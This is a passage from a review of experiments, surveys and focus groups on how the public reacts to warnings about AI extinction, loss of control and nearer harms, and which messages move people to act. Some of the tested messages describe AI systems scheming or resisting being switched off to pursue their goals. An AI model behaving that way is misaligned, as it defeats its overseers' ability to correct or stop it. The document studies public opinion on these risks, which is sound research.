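| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
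| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 predictions, meaning they recorded them publicly before collecting the data. If all 69 were wrong, three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent test by luck, so they also calculated P values adjusted for the number of tests, which is a stricter standard.

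The headlines persuaded people, but only slightly. An effect of 0.28 on a five-point scale is the average change that would result if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest did not move. The extinction warning made existential harm seem more possible in both studies that asked about capability.

Under the distraction hypothesis, ratings of immediate harms should fall. Six of the seven estimates rose, but only one of those increases remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

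### The result that looked like distraction

The exception was in the second study, where people who had read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. This might be a sign of distraction, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring tool less serious by comparison.

The adjusted P value was 0.051, and the usual threshold is 0.05. Results just above and just below the threshold are nearly equal evidence, so this one needed a second test. Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question again three weeks later, and the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance (P = 0.45). That P value implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the third study is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40, a range that excludes a fall of 0.42.

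Half the participants in the second study were British, while all those in the third were American. In the second, each person rated one statement about existential harms and one about immediate harms, but in the third everyone rated all of them. So even the control group in the third study had to think about several kinds of catastrophe, which could have hidden a difference between the groups. But the headlines raised the perceived capability for existential harm by almost the same amount in the third study as in the first, where each person rated just one statement per category, as in the second, so the longer questionnaire can't have hidden very much.

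The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which describes the results more fairly than the flat denial in their title. Their data are strong evidence against a large effect on individual readers, but do not rule out that extinction warnings make present harms seem slightly less important without making them seem less real.

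### What the headline studies leave open

Participants in these experiments read five headlines in a row on the same theme and answered the questions straight away. If extinction warnings distract people, the effect may take months of coverage to appear, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot detect it.

The sample was balanced for gender and political ideology, but people who regularly answer surveys for money may differ from the public in other ways, such as how much they use AI. All participants were from the United States or the United Kingdom.

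Warnings about extinction could also distract editors and legislators in ways that a questionnaire doesn't measure. People may not have a fixed amount of worry, as the research on COVID-19 and climate change suggests, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. A legislature that passes one AI law in five years has to decide what goes into it. A critic could accept every number in the table and still argue that newspapers give extinction too much space.

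There is some informal evidence on the political version of the claim. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said when the article came out that he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy had been distracted. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he argued, campaigners against extinction and campaigners against bias had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one informed observer's reading, and no experiment can show how American politics would have gone without the extinction statement.

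The article also concentrates on whether warnings about extinction distract people from nearer harms. Warnings about chatbots and jobs could also make people less interested in extinction, and campaigners who lead with nearer harms would want to know if this happens.

All the fieldwork took place between February and June 2024, when a headline about AI escaping control was a prediction. Since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, such a headline can report something that happened, which may make readers more willing to believe the next warning. But people who have read such headlines all summer may hardly react to five more. The break-in also blurs the categories, because it was an immediate harm to one company and many who wrote about it saw it as an early sign of loss of control.

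Without new experiments, the best evidence about the warnings of 2026 comes from people's own accounts. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults told an Opinium poll in September that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Most of them had only cut down. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share was about a third. If the warnings did change so many people's habits, their effect was far larger than any in the headline studies. But people often explain their own behaviour badly, and someone who lost interest in a chatbot before the warnings may sincerely believe that the warnings put them off.

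The same problem affects a small pilot by Noah Wilson, who believes that AI safety needs a mass movement. He gave people educational material about AI safety, and 79 percent then said they had become more concerned. Asking people whether a text has changed them encourages them to say yes, a problem that random assignment would have avoided.

### From concern to willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, was more interested in what people would do. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap", in which majorities say they are worried about AI and want stronger rules but few join a campaign or go to a demonstration. It proposed an experiment comparing several harms, including job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and existential risk. Participants would state their intentions and then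 have the chance to take a real action, such as signing a petition.

The organisation ran a larger version in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It tested 11 arguments, from environmental effects to job losses, according to its own account in Waging Nonviolence, *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Participants read about AI's harms before the researchers measured their willingness to act. Arguments about environmental damage scored highest, at 100 on the trial's index. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

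The strongest argument, environmental damage, scores exactly 100, so the index has almost certainly been scaled to it. The score of 14 would then mean that the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one, not that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. Both effects could be large or small. If the environmental argument made 7 more people in every 100 willing to act, the extinction argument would have added one. If it made 35 more willing, the extinction argument would have added five, which many campaigners would be happy with.

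Research on other subjects suggests that the true effects of AI warnings are probably small. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. Three of the most famous strategies had already done poorly in replication studies with 3,216 people.

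Detecting differences of that size takes many participants. The trial had 3,467, or about 315 per argument if they were spread evenly over the 11 arguments. If around a quarter of each group signed a petition, the margin of error on the difference between two arguments would be about 7 percentage points. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether the job loss argument works better than the one about harm to relationships. The gap between first and last place is more likely to be real, and existential risk also came last in the message ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues.

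More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. This shows that many people will sign one after reading about AI's harms, though some of them would no doubt have signed without reading anything. The figure combines people who read about different harms, such as water use and extinction, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded the signers.

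Social Change Lab found that willingness to act went with anger, a sense that the harm was happening now, and concern for other people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the arguments but not people's anger, and angry people may be readier to act on almost anything. Still, it could explain why extinction did badly. A reader can be angry with a company that drains a town's water supply, but a future superintelligence hasn't done anything yet. An argument that named the laboratories building it might have scored higher by giving readers a target for their anger.

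The environmental argument also has the advantage that there is often a building to oppose. The account in Waging Nonviolence cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant. Their reasons included water, energy, land use, noise and not having been asked for consent. Residents who object to a data centre can go to a planning meeting and vote out the councillors who approved it. In research on health campaigns, frightening messages are more effective when they come with a credible remedy of this kind.

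Complaints about AI's environmental damage had risen quickly. *What concerns people about AI*, an October 2025 survey of separate worries, left out the effects of data centres on local communities, explaining that this concern became prominent only during the research. Five months later, the environmental argument was the strongest of the 11 that Social Change Lab tested. Repeating the trial after the break-in and resignations of 2026 might produce a different order.

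The result matters more to campaigners who want large numbers of people to join something than to anyone trying to persuade 50 legislators. Signing a petition because of water use also does not mean supporting a treaty on superintelligence. Social Change Lab listed several ways its project could fail, including the possibility that messages effective in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

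The trial and the headline studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different effects of a warning. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but someone can believe that and still see no reason to sign anything.

### Stories with a victim, fear and hope

An earlier experiment tried to make warnings more effective without changing the risk they described. In 2023 Tabi Ward and colleagues prepared two versions of short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem in statistics. ChatGPT drafted the stories, and the researchers edited the two versions to match as closely as possible in length and tone.

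In one experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Every story raised concern. Stories about one victim raised it significantly more than statistics did, and readers also found them more vivid.

The difference between the two versions is a more reliable result than the overall rise in concern. Concern might have risen partly because people had just spent several minutes thinking about AI, but this applies equally to both versions. The claim that vividness caused the difference is weaker, because the researchers varied the type of story and only measured how vivid it seemed. The difference could also arise because a story about one person is easier to follow or makes the reader angry on the victim's behalf.

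This finding seems unfavourable to extinction warnings, which have billions of potential victims and no actual ones. Yet the most compelling story, about a person poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was invented, while the others came from news reports. A hypothetical disaster can evidently move readers as long as it harms a particular person. A writer could try the same with loss of control, for example by following one nurse on the day a hospital's systems stop responding to staff.

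Ward and her colleagues did not claim that raising concern is always good. They mentioned the television drama *Chernobyl*, which may have made people more afraid of nuclear power than the evidence justifies. Raising concern is useful only if readers also come to believe something true, and the experiment did not test whether its readers understood the risk better.

Another early experiment, with 1,200 Americans, varied the emotion in messages about existential and catastrophic risk from AI. Some participants read a frightening message, some a hopeful one and some a mixture, and a control group read none of them. All three messages made the risk seem greater, the frightening one most of all. The frightening message also had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, which the open letter of March 2023 had proposed.

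The hopeful message produced the most support for regulating AI. The researchers attributed this to efficacy, the belief that regulation would work, which the message also increased. Campaigners may therefore need the frightening message for readers who doubt that the danger exists, and the hopeful one for readers who are already convinced but unsure that a law could help. Both messages also made people more likely to say that they would look for more information or discuss the subject, but the researchers did not check whether anybody did.

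### Who delivers the warning

Almost nobody has tested whether the same extinction warning works better from one speaker than from another. Surveys offer little support for the suggestion, sometimes made by sceptics, that the public ignores warnings because most of the people giving them are white men from the technology industry. In these surveys, women are more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to favour a pause. But surveys of attitudes cannot replace an experiment that randomly assigns people to hear the warning from different speakers.

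Brodeur, Cook and Valenta varied the messenger in a preregistered experiment in 2025 with 2,142 Americans, who read positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment from either a scientist or a journalist. Scientists have obvious expertise on energy use, which can be measured. But the public has mostly heard about extinction from company heads with a commercial interest and from employees who have resigned, and the experiment included neither. We can only guess whether Jacob Coxon's post would have reached as many people, or persuaded them as well, with a professor's name on it.

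A researcher could cheaply test whether the speaker's identity affects how people respond to a warning. Everyone would read the same paragraph about loss of control, attributed to an AI company's current chief executive, an engineer who has left the company, or a scientist with no connection to it. All three speakers would have to have publicly endorsed the paragraph, so that the study did not attribute invented words to anyone.

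### Obsolescence as a frame of its own

No randomised trial appears to have tested warnings about human obsolescence on their own. Researchers have tested warnings about job loss several times, but usually as an immediate harm, alongside bias and misinformation. The 11 arguments in Social Change Lab's trial included job loss and harm to relationships, which overlap with obsolescence but are not the same.

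To separate the two, an experiment would need a text in which people lose their usefulness but not their income. One group could read about a town where AI makes the decisions and residents live well on a monthly payment, and another about the same town with unemployment and no payment. If the first group were just as concerned, people would be objecting to the loss of influence, and a larger payment would not reassure them.

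*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Social Europe, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that asked people for their views on regulating AI at work under different employment scenarios. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms any extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed preferences across the political spectrum, and supporters of the radical right were as sensitive to job losses as other respondents.

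If people tolerate job losses more easily when firms profit from them, the healthy-looking economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe could make them less inclined to object to the process that obsolescence warnings are about. The survey doesn't show whether this would happen, because its scenarios covered employment but not the loss of political power. Its respondents were also thinking about regulation at work, where a profitable firm may at least be able to compensate the people it dismisses.

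In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, the largest experiment on AI and work, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded real signatures on Change.org petitions. Participants knew little about AI and automation, were widely pessimistic about the effects on jobs and wanted a good deal of government action. Despite these views, AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in these countries.

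The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", gives its main conclusion. Campaigners who hope that a fight between parties will push AI up voters' priorities may lose signatures instead. This would be a particular problem for anyone warning about obsolescence. A campaigner can talk about a lethal virus without taking sides on taxes, but it is much harder to explain what people lose when nobody needs their labour without discussing who owns the machines, who pays for everyone else's living and who gets to decide.

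## Message comparisons, focus groups and audience surveys

Campaigners usually test messages by showing people several and asking which is best, playing a script to a small group, or questioning an audience before and after a talk. They seldom run randomised trials. These methods are quick and cheap, but most of the people who have used them on AI warnings want stricter rules for AI, so it helps to know who did each study and why.

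### Eighteen messages, four at a time

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 short messages about the dangers of AI to find out which would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length so that nobody would prefer one just for being shorter.

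Over two days, 1,063 people answered 15 online questions each. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared about 3,540 times across the whole sample.

This is the MaxDiff method. Its simplest score subtracts a message's "least" picks from its "most" picks and divides the result by the number of times the message appeared. An average message would be picked as "most" in a quarter of its sets and "least" in another quarter, so it would score zero. Trippenbach and colleagues do not give their formula, but they explain that messages averaging zero were picked as best and worst about equally often, which fits this method.

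The researchers used MaxDiff, which makes people choose between items, because people tend to give high ratings when they rate items one by one. A father asked to rate each danger from 1 to 10 may give them all a 9, which doesn't show which one matters most to him.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

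Each theme's score depends on only three sentences, so a single sentence can change it a lot. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that sentence, the theme would have scored about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its presentation. Better wording might still have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not to the level of jobs.

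Age made some difference. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs. Those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is slightly overstated. If the sample matched the adult population, it included only about 130 people aged 18 to 24, so the fourth-place ranking may be due to chance.

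Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank) and Blue State, an agency that plans campaigns for non-profits and political clients. They fear extinction themselves, so they had no obvious wish for warnings about it to score badly, but they ran the test to support an argument they had already made, that such warnings fail for psychological reasons. A low score also suited the strategy of the Seismic Foundation, which had told the press earlier in the year that a scandal involving children, elections or relationships could set off a surge of public engagement.

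### Losing a comparison and still raising concern

The scores in a MaxDiff test add up to zero if every message appears equally often, because each question produces one "most" pick and one "least" pick. Even if all 18 messages in a test were strong, some would score below zero and one would come last.

In a hypothetical study, 40 percent of people who read no message are very worried about AI, and four other groups each read one message.

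| Message read alone | Very worried afterwards | Rise | Place when people compare all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50% | 10 points | 1 |
| Children | 49% | 9 points | 2 |
| Weapons | 48% | 8 points | 3 |
| Extinction | 47% | 7 points | 4 |

If everyone who saw all four messages together agreed with this order, extinction would score −1, the worst possible result, even though it had made 7 more people in every 100 very worried. Jobs would score +1. The scores would be the same if all four messages had made people less worried, as long as jobs reduced worry the least and extinction the most.

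In the 2024 headline experiments, people who read only about AI's catastrophic risks came to think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. They were not asked whether the headlines were more compelling than a story about job losses.

Asking about each message separately shows how many people agree and disagree with it, which a direct comparison doesn't. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, asked American voters about public figures' statements on AI. Its report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that calls for caution won much more agreement than sweeping praise. Sam Altman's statement that AI would bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress would therefore probably lose a direct comparison with a call for careful stewardship, but 38 percent of voters agreed with it and 18 percent disagreed.

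A comparison can only show which of the tested messages did best. The six themes did not include misinformation or the environment, yet environmental damage was the strongest argument in Social Change Lab's British trial, which the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends to campaigners. Job loss did much worse in that trial. Extinction came last in both studies, although they used different methods in different countries, so the evidence that it is a weak reason to act is firmer than the evidence for any rival argument.

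Jobs may also be a weaker campaign theme than their first-place ranking suggests. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about work but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. People who find a message about redundancies compelling may therefore retrain rather than campaign, though the researchers did not test this by offering them a petition to sign.

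### Sixteen concerns, rated one by one

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey by Clearer Thinking, which publishes articles and tools about reasoning. Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, which did not include data centres. Respondents saw the problems one at a time, in random order, and rated their concern about each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned).

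Misinformation ranked first, scams second and authoritarian control third. Job loss was fourth, handing more and more control to AI systems was seventh, and superintelligence was thirteenth. Only low-quality AI content, relationships with chatbots and the possible suffering of AI systems ranked lower.

In a forced choice, superintelligence would have lost most of its comparisons. But its average was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as were the averages for all the other problems except the suffering of AI systems. The typical respondent was worried about superintelligence but more worried about other things, which fits the earlier example of the nurse.

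Respondents read that handing over control would leave people with less say over decisions and the future, which is close to what obsolescence warnings describe. They also read that a superintelligence might gain the power to shape civilization and might harm humanity. The gradual loss of control ranked six places above the more dramatic danger from a superintelligence. With 403 respondents, many neighbouring averages were too close to separate, so the exact ranks are unreliable. The suffering of AI systems ranked last by a clear margin, and a smaller gap separated the top three problems from the bottom twelve.

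Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) also ranks misinformation first. The polling company surveyed 1,519 people in May 2026, and 86 percent were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in what AI produces, compared with 82 percent for job loss and 81 percent for bias. A theme that worries this many people might have done well in the October 2025 message test.

Concern about AI's effect on relationships depends on how the question is worded. The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey asked about disruption to human relationships in general, and slightly more people were concerned about that (60 percent) than about AI's effect on jobs (57 percent). In Travis M.'s survey, which asked about people forming bonds with AI companions, relationships came fifteenth on the list. Someone may worry that phones and chatbots are making her children lonely without caring much whether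 a stranger falls in love with a chatbot.

Asked about AI in general, 55 percent of respondents chose one of the two highest levels of concern for its effects on society, and 35 percent did so for its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4 percent were more worried for themselves than for society. These results bear on arguments about why warnings fail, because they don't fit some campaigners' assumption that people care only about what affects them personally.

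People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the rest. All the correlations between the 16 concerns were positive, and they averaged 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. If fear of superintelligence crowded out fear of bias, some of these correlations would probably be negative. The correlations are weaker evidence than an experiment, because a generally anxious person will report high concern about everything.

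Clearer Thinking also ran a small experiment within the survey, randomly assigning 200 people to read a one-sentence definition of each problem and 203 to read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with a warning that losing control of one could mean "the end of all life on earth". Average concern across all the problems was 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance.

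Travis M. concludes that detailed descriptions do not meaningfully raise concern, but a more cautious reading is that any effect was too small to detect with 403 participants. Even the short definition of superintelligence mentioned possible harm to humanity, so the experiment tested the effect of adding detail to a warning, not of hearing one. Many participants may also have already made up their minds, since 74 percent said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI.

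Clearer Thinking recruited all the participants through its own platform, Positly, and publishing a study helps to advertise the service. It also hopes the problems will be solved, so it welcomed the lack of a clear split between conservatives and progressives. Neither interest gives it an obvious reason to favour one concern over another.

### Finding the people most likely to act

A message that fails with the average person may still work with a smaller group that signs petitions and goes to meetings. The Seismic Foundation looked for such groups in its five-country survey of June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the method, which had four steps:

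1. Respondents answered 15 questions, each with two opposite statements, by placing themselves somewhere between the two.
2. Principal component analysis, a way of merging questions that people tend to answer alike, turned the 15 answers into a few combined scores. The first three captured 49 percent of the variation.
3. A Gaussian mixture model divided the respondents into 20 overlapping groups, each with its own typical pattern of scores.
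4. The researchers picked out five groups that were more worried about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action.

The model estimates how likely a person is to belong to each group by multiplying the group's share of the population by how typical the person's scores are of that group. Suppose group A is 10 percent of the population, group B is 5 percent, and a woman's scores are three times as typical of B as of A. The products are 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for A and 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for B, so she has a 60 percent chance of belonging to B, ignoring the other 18 groups. The researchers then count her as a full member of B, which makes the groups look more distinct in the published results than they are.

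Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of the five groups to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people in the five countries, are mostly well-educated office workers who use AI eagerly and go to protests more often than their neighbours. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their jobs. In focus groups, they described this as part of a wider loss of control.

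"World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are somewhat older, richer and more socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and 60 percent think there is too little regulation of AI. They consider their own jobs fairly safe and worry more about future generations, climate change and the use of AI to make decisions in war. A message about losing one's job may therefore not interest them, but a warning about a danger to everyone might.

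Nobody has tested that. The survey took place four months before the message comparison, which used a different and entirely American sample, and the paper gives no message scores for the two groups. The Seismic Foundation also chose the groups because they were worried and politically active, so those traits are not findings. The analysis contributes an estimate of how many such people there are and a description of them.

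Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, published a follow-up with the Seismic Foundation in June 2026. Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries had been a year earlier. They were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment, and they expected AI to worsen the two problems they considered most serious: war and terrorism, and crime and violence. Healthcare was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help.

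A Swedish campaigner could use this to connect AI with problems that voters already rank high, without first persuading them that AI is itself a problem. The comparison with the other countries is less useful, because Swedes may have been gloomier than Germans or Poles all along, or everyone may have become gloomier in a year.

### Conservatives and liberals with dials

Engagious runs the *Swing Voter Project*, a series of monthly online focus groups with Americans who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Donald Trump in 2024. In July and August 2026 the firm tested messages about AI in two rounds on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they liked or disliked. A moderator then asks the group about it.

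Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends telling the story in this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face break-in as the example.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
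4. Government measures, which the speaker presents as necessary because companies do not take safety seriously enough.

The script contained six proposals. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and install a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

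In the first round, participants were told to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, more details of the Hugging Face break-in became public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and warnings of future problems no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

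This conflicts with the idea that much of the public cannot engage with extinction warnings. If the first audiences had been avoiding thoughts of death, a news story should not have changed much. They seem to have wanted evidence that such things could happen, which is reasonable. But this is based on a few focus groups.

Participants supported the six measures in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners who only want those measures may not need extinction warnings. The warnings could still matter if they made people care enough about the measures to base their votes on them, but the focus groups could not show whether they did.

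Conservatives reluctantly accepted regulation. They preferred specific measures to the phrase "more regulation", and they worried more than liberals did about China obtaining advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals, including one woman who asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", doubted that regulation would work.

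The second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. In response, participants mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that such films make an AI takeover seem too silly for serious debate. Engagious thinks that mentioning them gave people a familiar reference point. Both could be right, since a listener who has already thought of the Terminator may relax once the speaker brings it up.

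Engagious does not name the client that paid for the research. The client probably wants regulation, because Engagious describes its main finding as "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" and calls the arguments in a rival "techno-optimistic" script weak. Participants did not believe the rival script's claims about health, food and the economy. A company trying to sell AI might have written a better version, and nobody outside the project can check whether the two scripts tested were equally good.

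Engagious does not give the size of the groups either. In a group of ten, one person's change of mind moves the result by 10 percentage points. A confident speaker can also sway the rest of a focus group, and participants know which answers the moderator has been leading up to.

The improvement between rounds has several possible causes besides the break-in. Engagious also added the remark about science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. The later groups met two to three weeks after the earlier ones, when there had been more news about AI. To isolate the effect of the break-in, Engagious would have had to randomly assign participants to hear one of two scripts that differed only in that passage.

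The recommended order has even less support. Engagious expected from the start that people would need to hear about current problems before future ones, and it does not report testing the reverse order. The dial tests show that this sequence can hold an audience's attention, but another might do so equally well.

### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied people who heard the whole argument that AI threatens human extinction, instead of one sentence. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier AI because they learn from human writing. The audience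 asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

People answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. One asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead "largely unimpeded". Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

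The change depended on how much they already knew about the subject. One person who had heard nothing about it appears only in the last row of the table.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
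| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, but they acknowledge that this is a guess based on only two people.

They asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who has just heard several new arguments may realise that she had known less than she thought, and answer "a little" when an hour earlier she would have said "a moderate amount". People who changed their minds would be especially likely to do this, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they are.

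The paper also reports that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the rise of about 6 points in the average is the better summary. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of that range as the answer. The median person moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range. Someone who went from 59 to 61 percent would have counted as moving 20 points.

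Luck is an unlikely explanation. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Kestin and Soares compare two assumptions: that each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being a rise, and that rises and falls were equally likely. The ratio of the probabilities is

(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734.

The results are therefore about 3,700 times more probable under the first assumption. The ratio says nothing about why people changed their answers.

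Without a control group, the arguments are only one possible explanation for the change in the audience's answers. After an hour of listening to a speaker, people may feel they ought to agree with him a little more, even in an anonymous poll. Those he persuaded may also have been more willing to answer a second time, and 40 people's first questionnaires could not be matched to a second. To deal with both problems, the organisers could have invited twice as many people as the hall could hold, admitted half of them at random, and sent everyone the same questions the next day.

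The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. These figures come from different years, but people who attend a talk about a book with that title are clearly more interested in the subject than most. The talk shows that interested people will listen to the full argument and that some will find it stronger than they expected, but not how people who would never have attended would react.

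Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. He is also president of MIRI, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. One of the event's hosts was a bookshop. Soares and Kestin, who had a less direct interest, published their exact questions, response rates and a long list of limitations, so readers can judge most of these problems for themselves.

### Four explanations of the same danger

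In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared ways of explaining catastrophic risk in about three minutes of reading. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts, 25 to each. Twenty were friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific.

The first text reported that many experts were worried. The second explained that an AI system may take its goals too literally and seek resources or resist being switched off to achieve them. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell an honest candidate from a schemer. The fourth was a story in which businesses and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI until nobody can take them back.

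Afterwards Wilson asked whether the reading had changed people's concern about catastrophic risks and scored the answers from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). The story of gradual loss of control averaged 1.88, the experts' views 1.52, the eight-year-old 1.36 and the explanation of literal goals 1.24. The story also produced the largest reported rise in support for regulation.

If all four texts worked equally well, differences at least this large between their average concern scores would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time (P = 0.179). The story also took the longest to read. Still, its first place is consistent with the Clearer Thinking survey, where the gradual danger also ranked above superintelligence. A larger study could test whether people find it easier to believe in losing control one decision at a time.

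Wilson's main result, that 79 percent became more concerned, relies on people's own accounts of the change. The wording of his question tilted the answers further, because it offered three options for being more concerned and only one for being less.

Wilson ran the pilot while taking a course with BlueDot Impact, which teaches people about AI safety, and he wants to build a mass movement to slow AI development. By the time he discussed the results with readers, he was helping to run workshops for the AI Safety Awareness Foundation, which relies on explanations like these to change minds.

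Kestin and Soares asked a Harvard audience for a probability estimate twice, an hour apart, and calculated the change themselves. A third of the audience gave a higher estimate the second time. More than twice that share of Wilson's readers reported that they were more concerned after three minutes. The difference between probability and concern, and the Harvard audience's high starting estimates, may explain some of the gap, but the way Wilson asked his question probably explains much of it.

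## The reasons people give for rejecting the warning

Researchers who test messages learn which warnings are ineffective, but they seldom ask people why. In 2023, however, the research organisation Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, showed them the 2023 extinction statement and asked them to explain briefly why they agreed or disagreed.

### What people wrote in 2023

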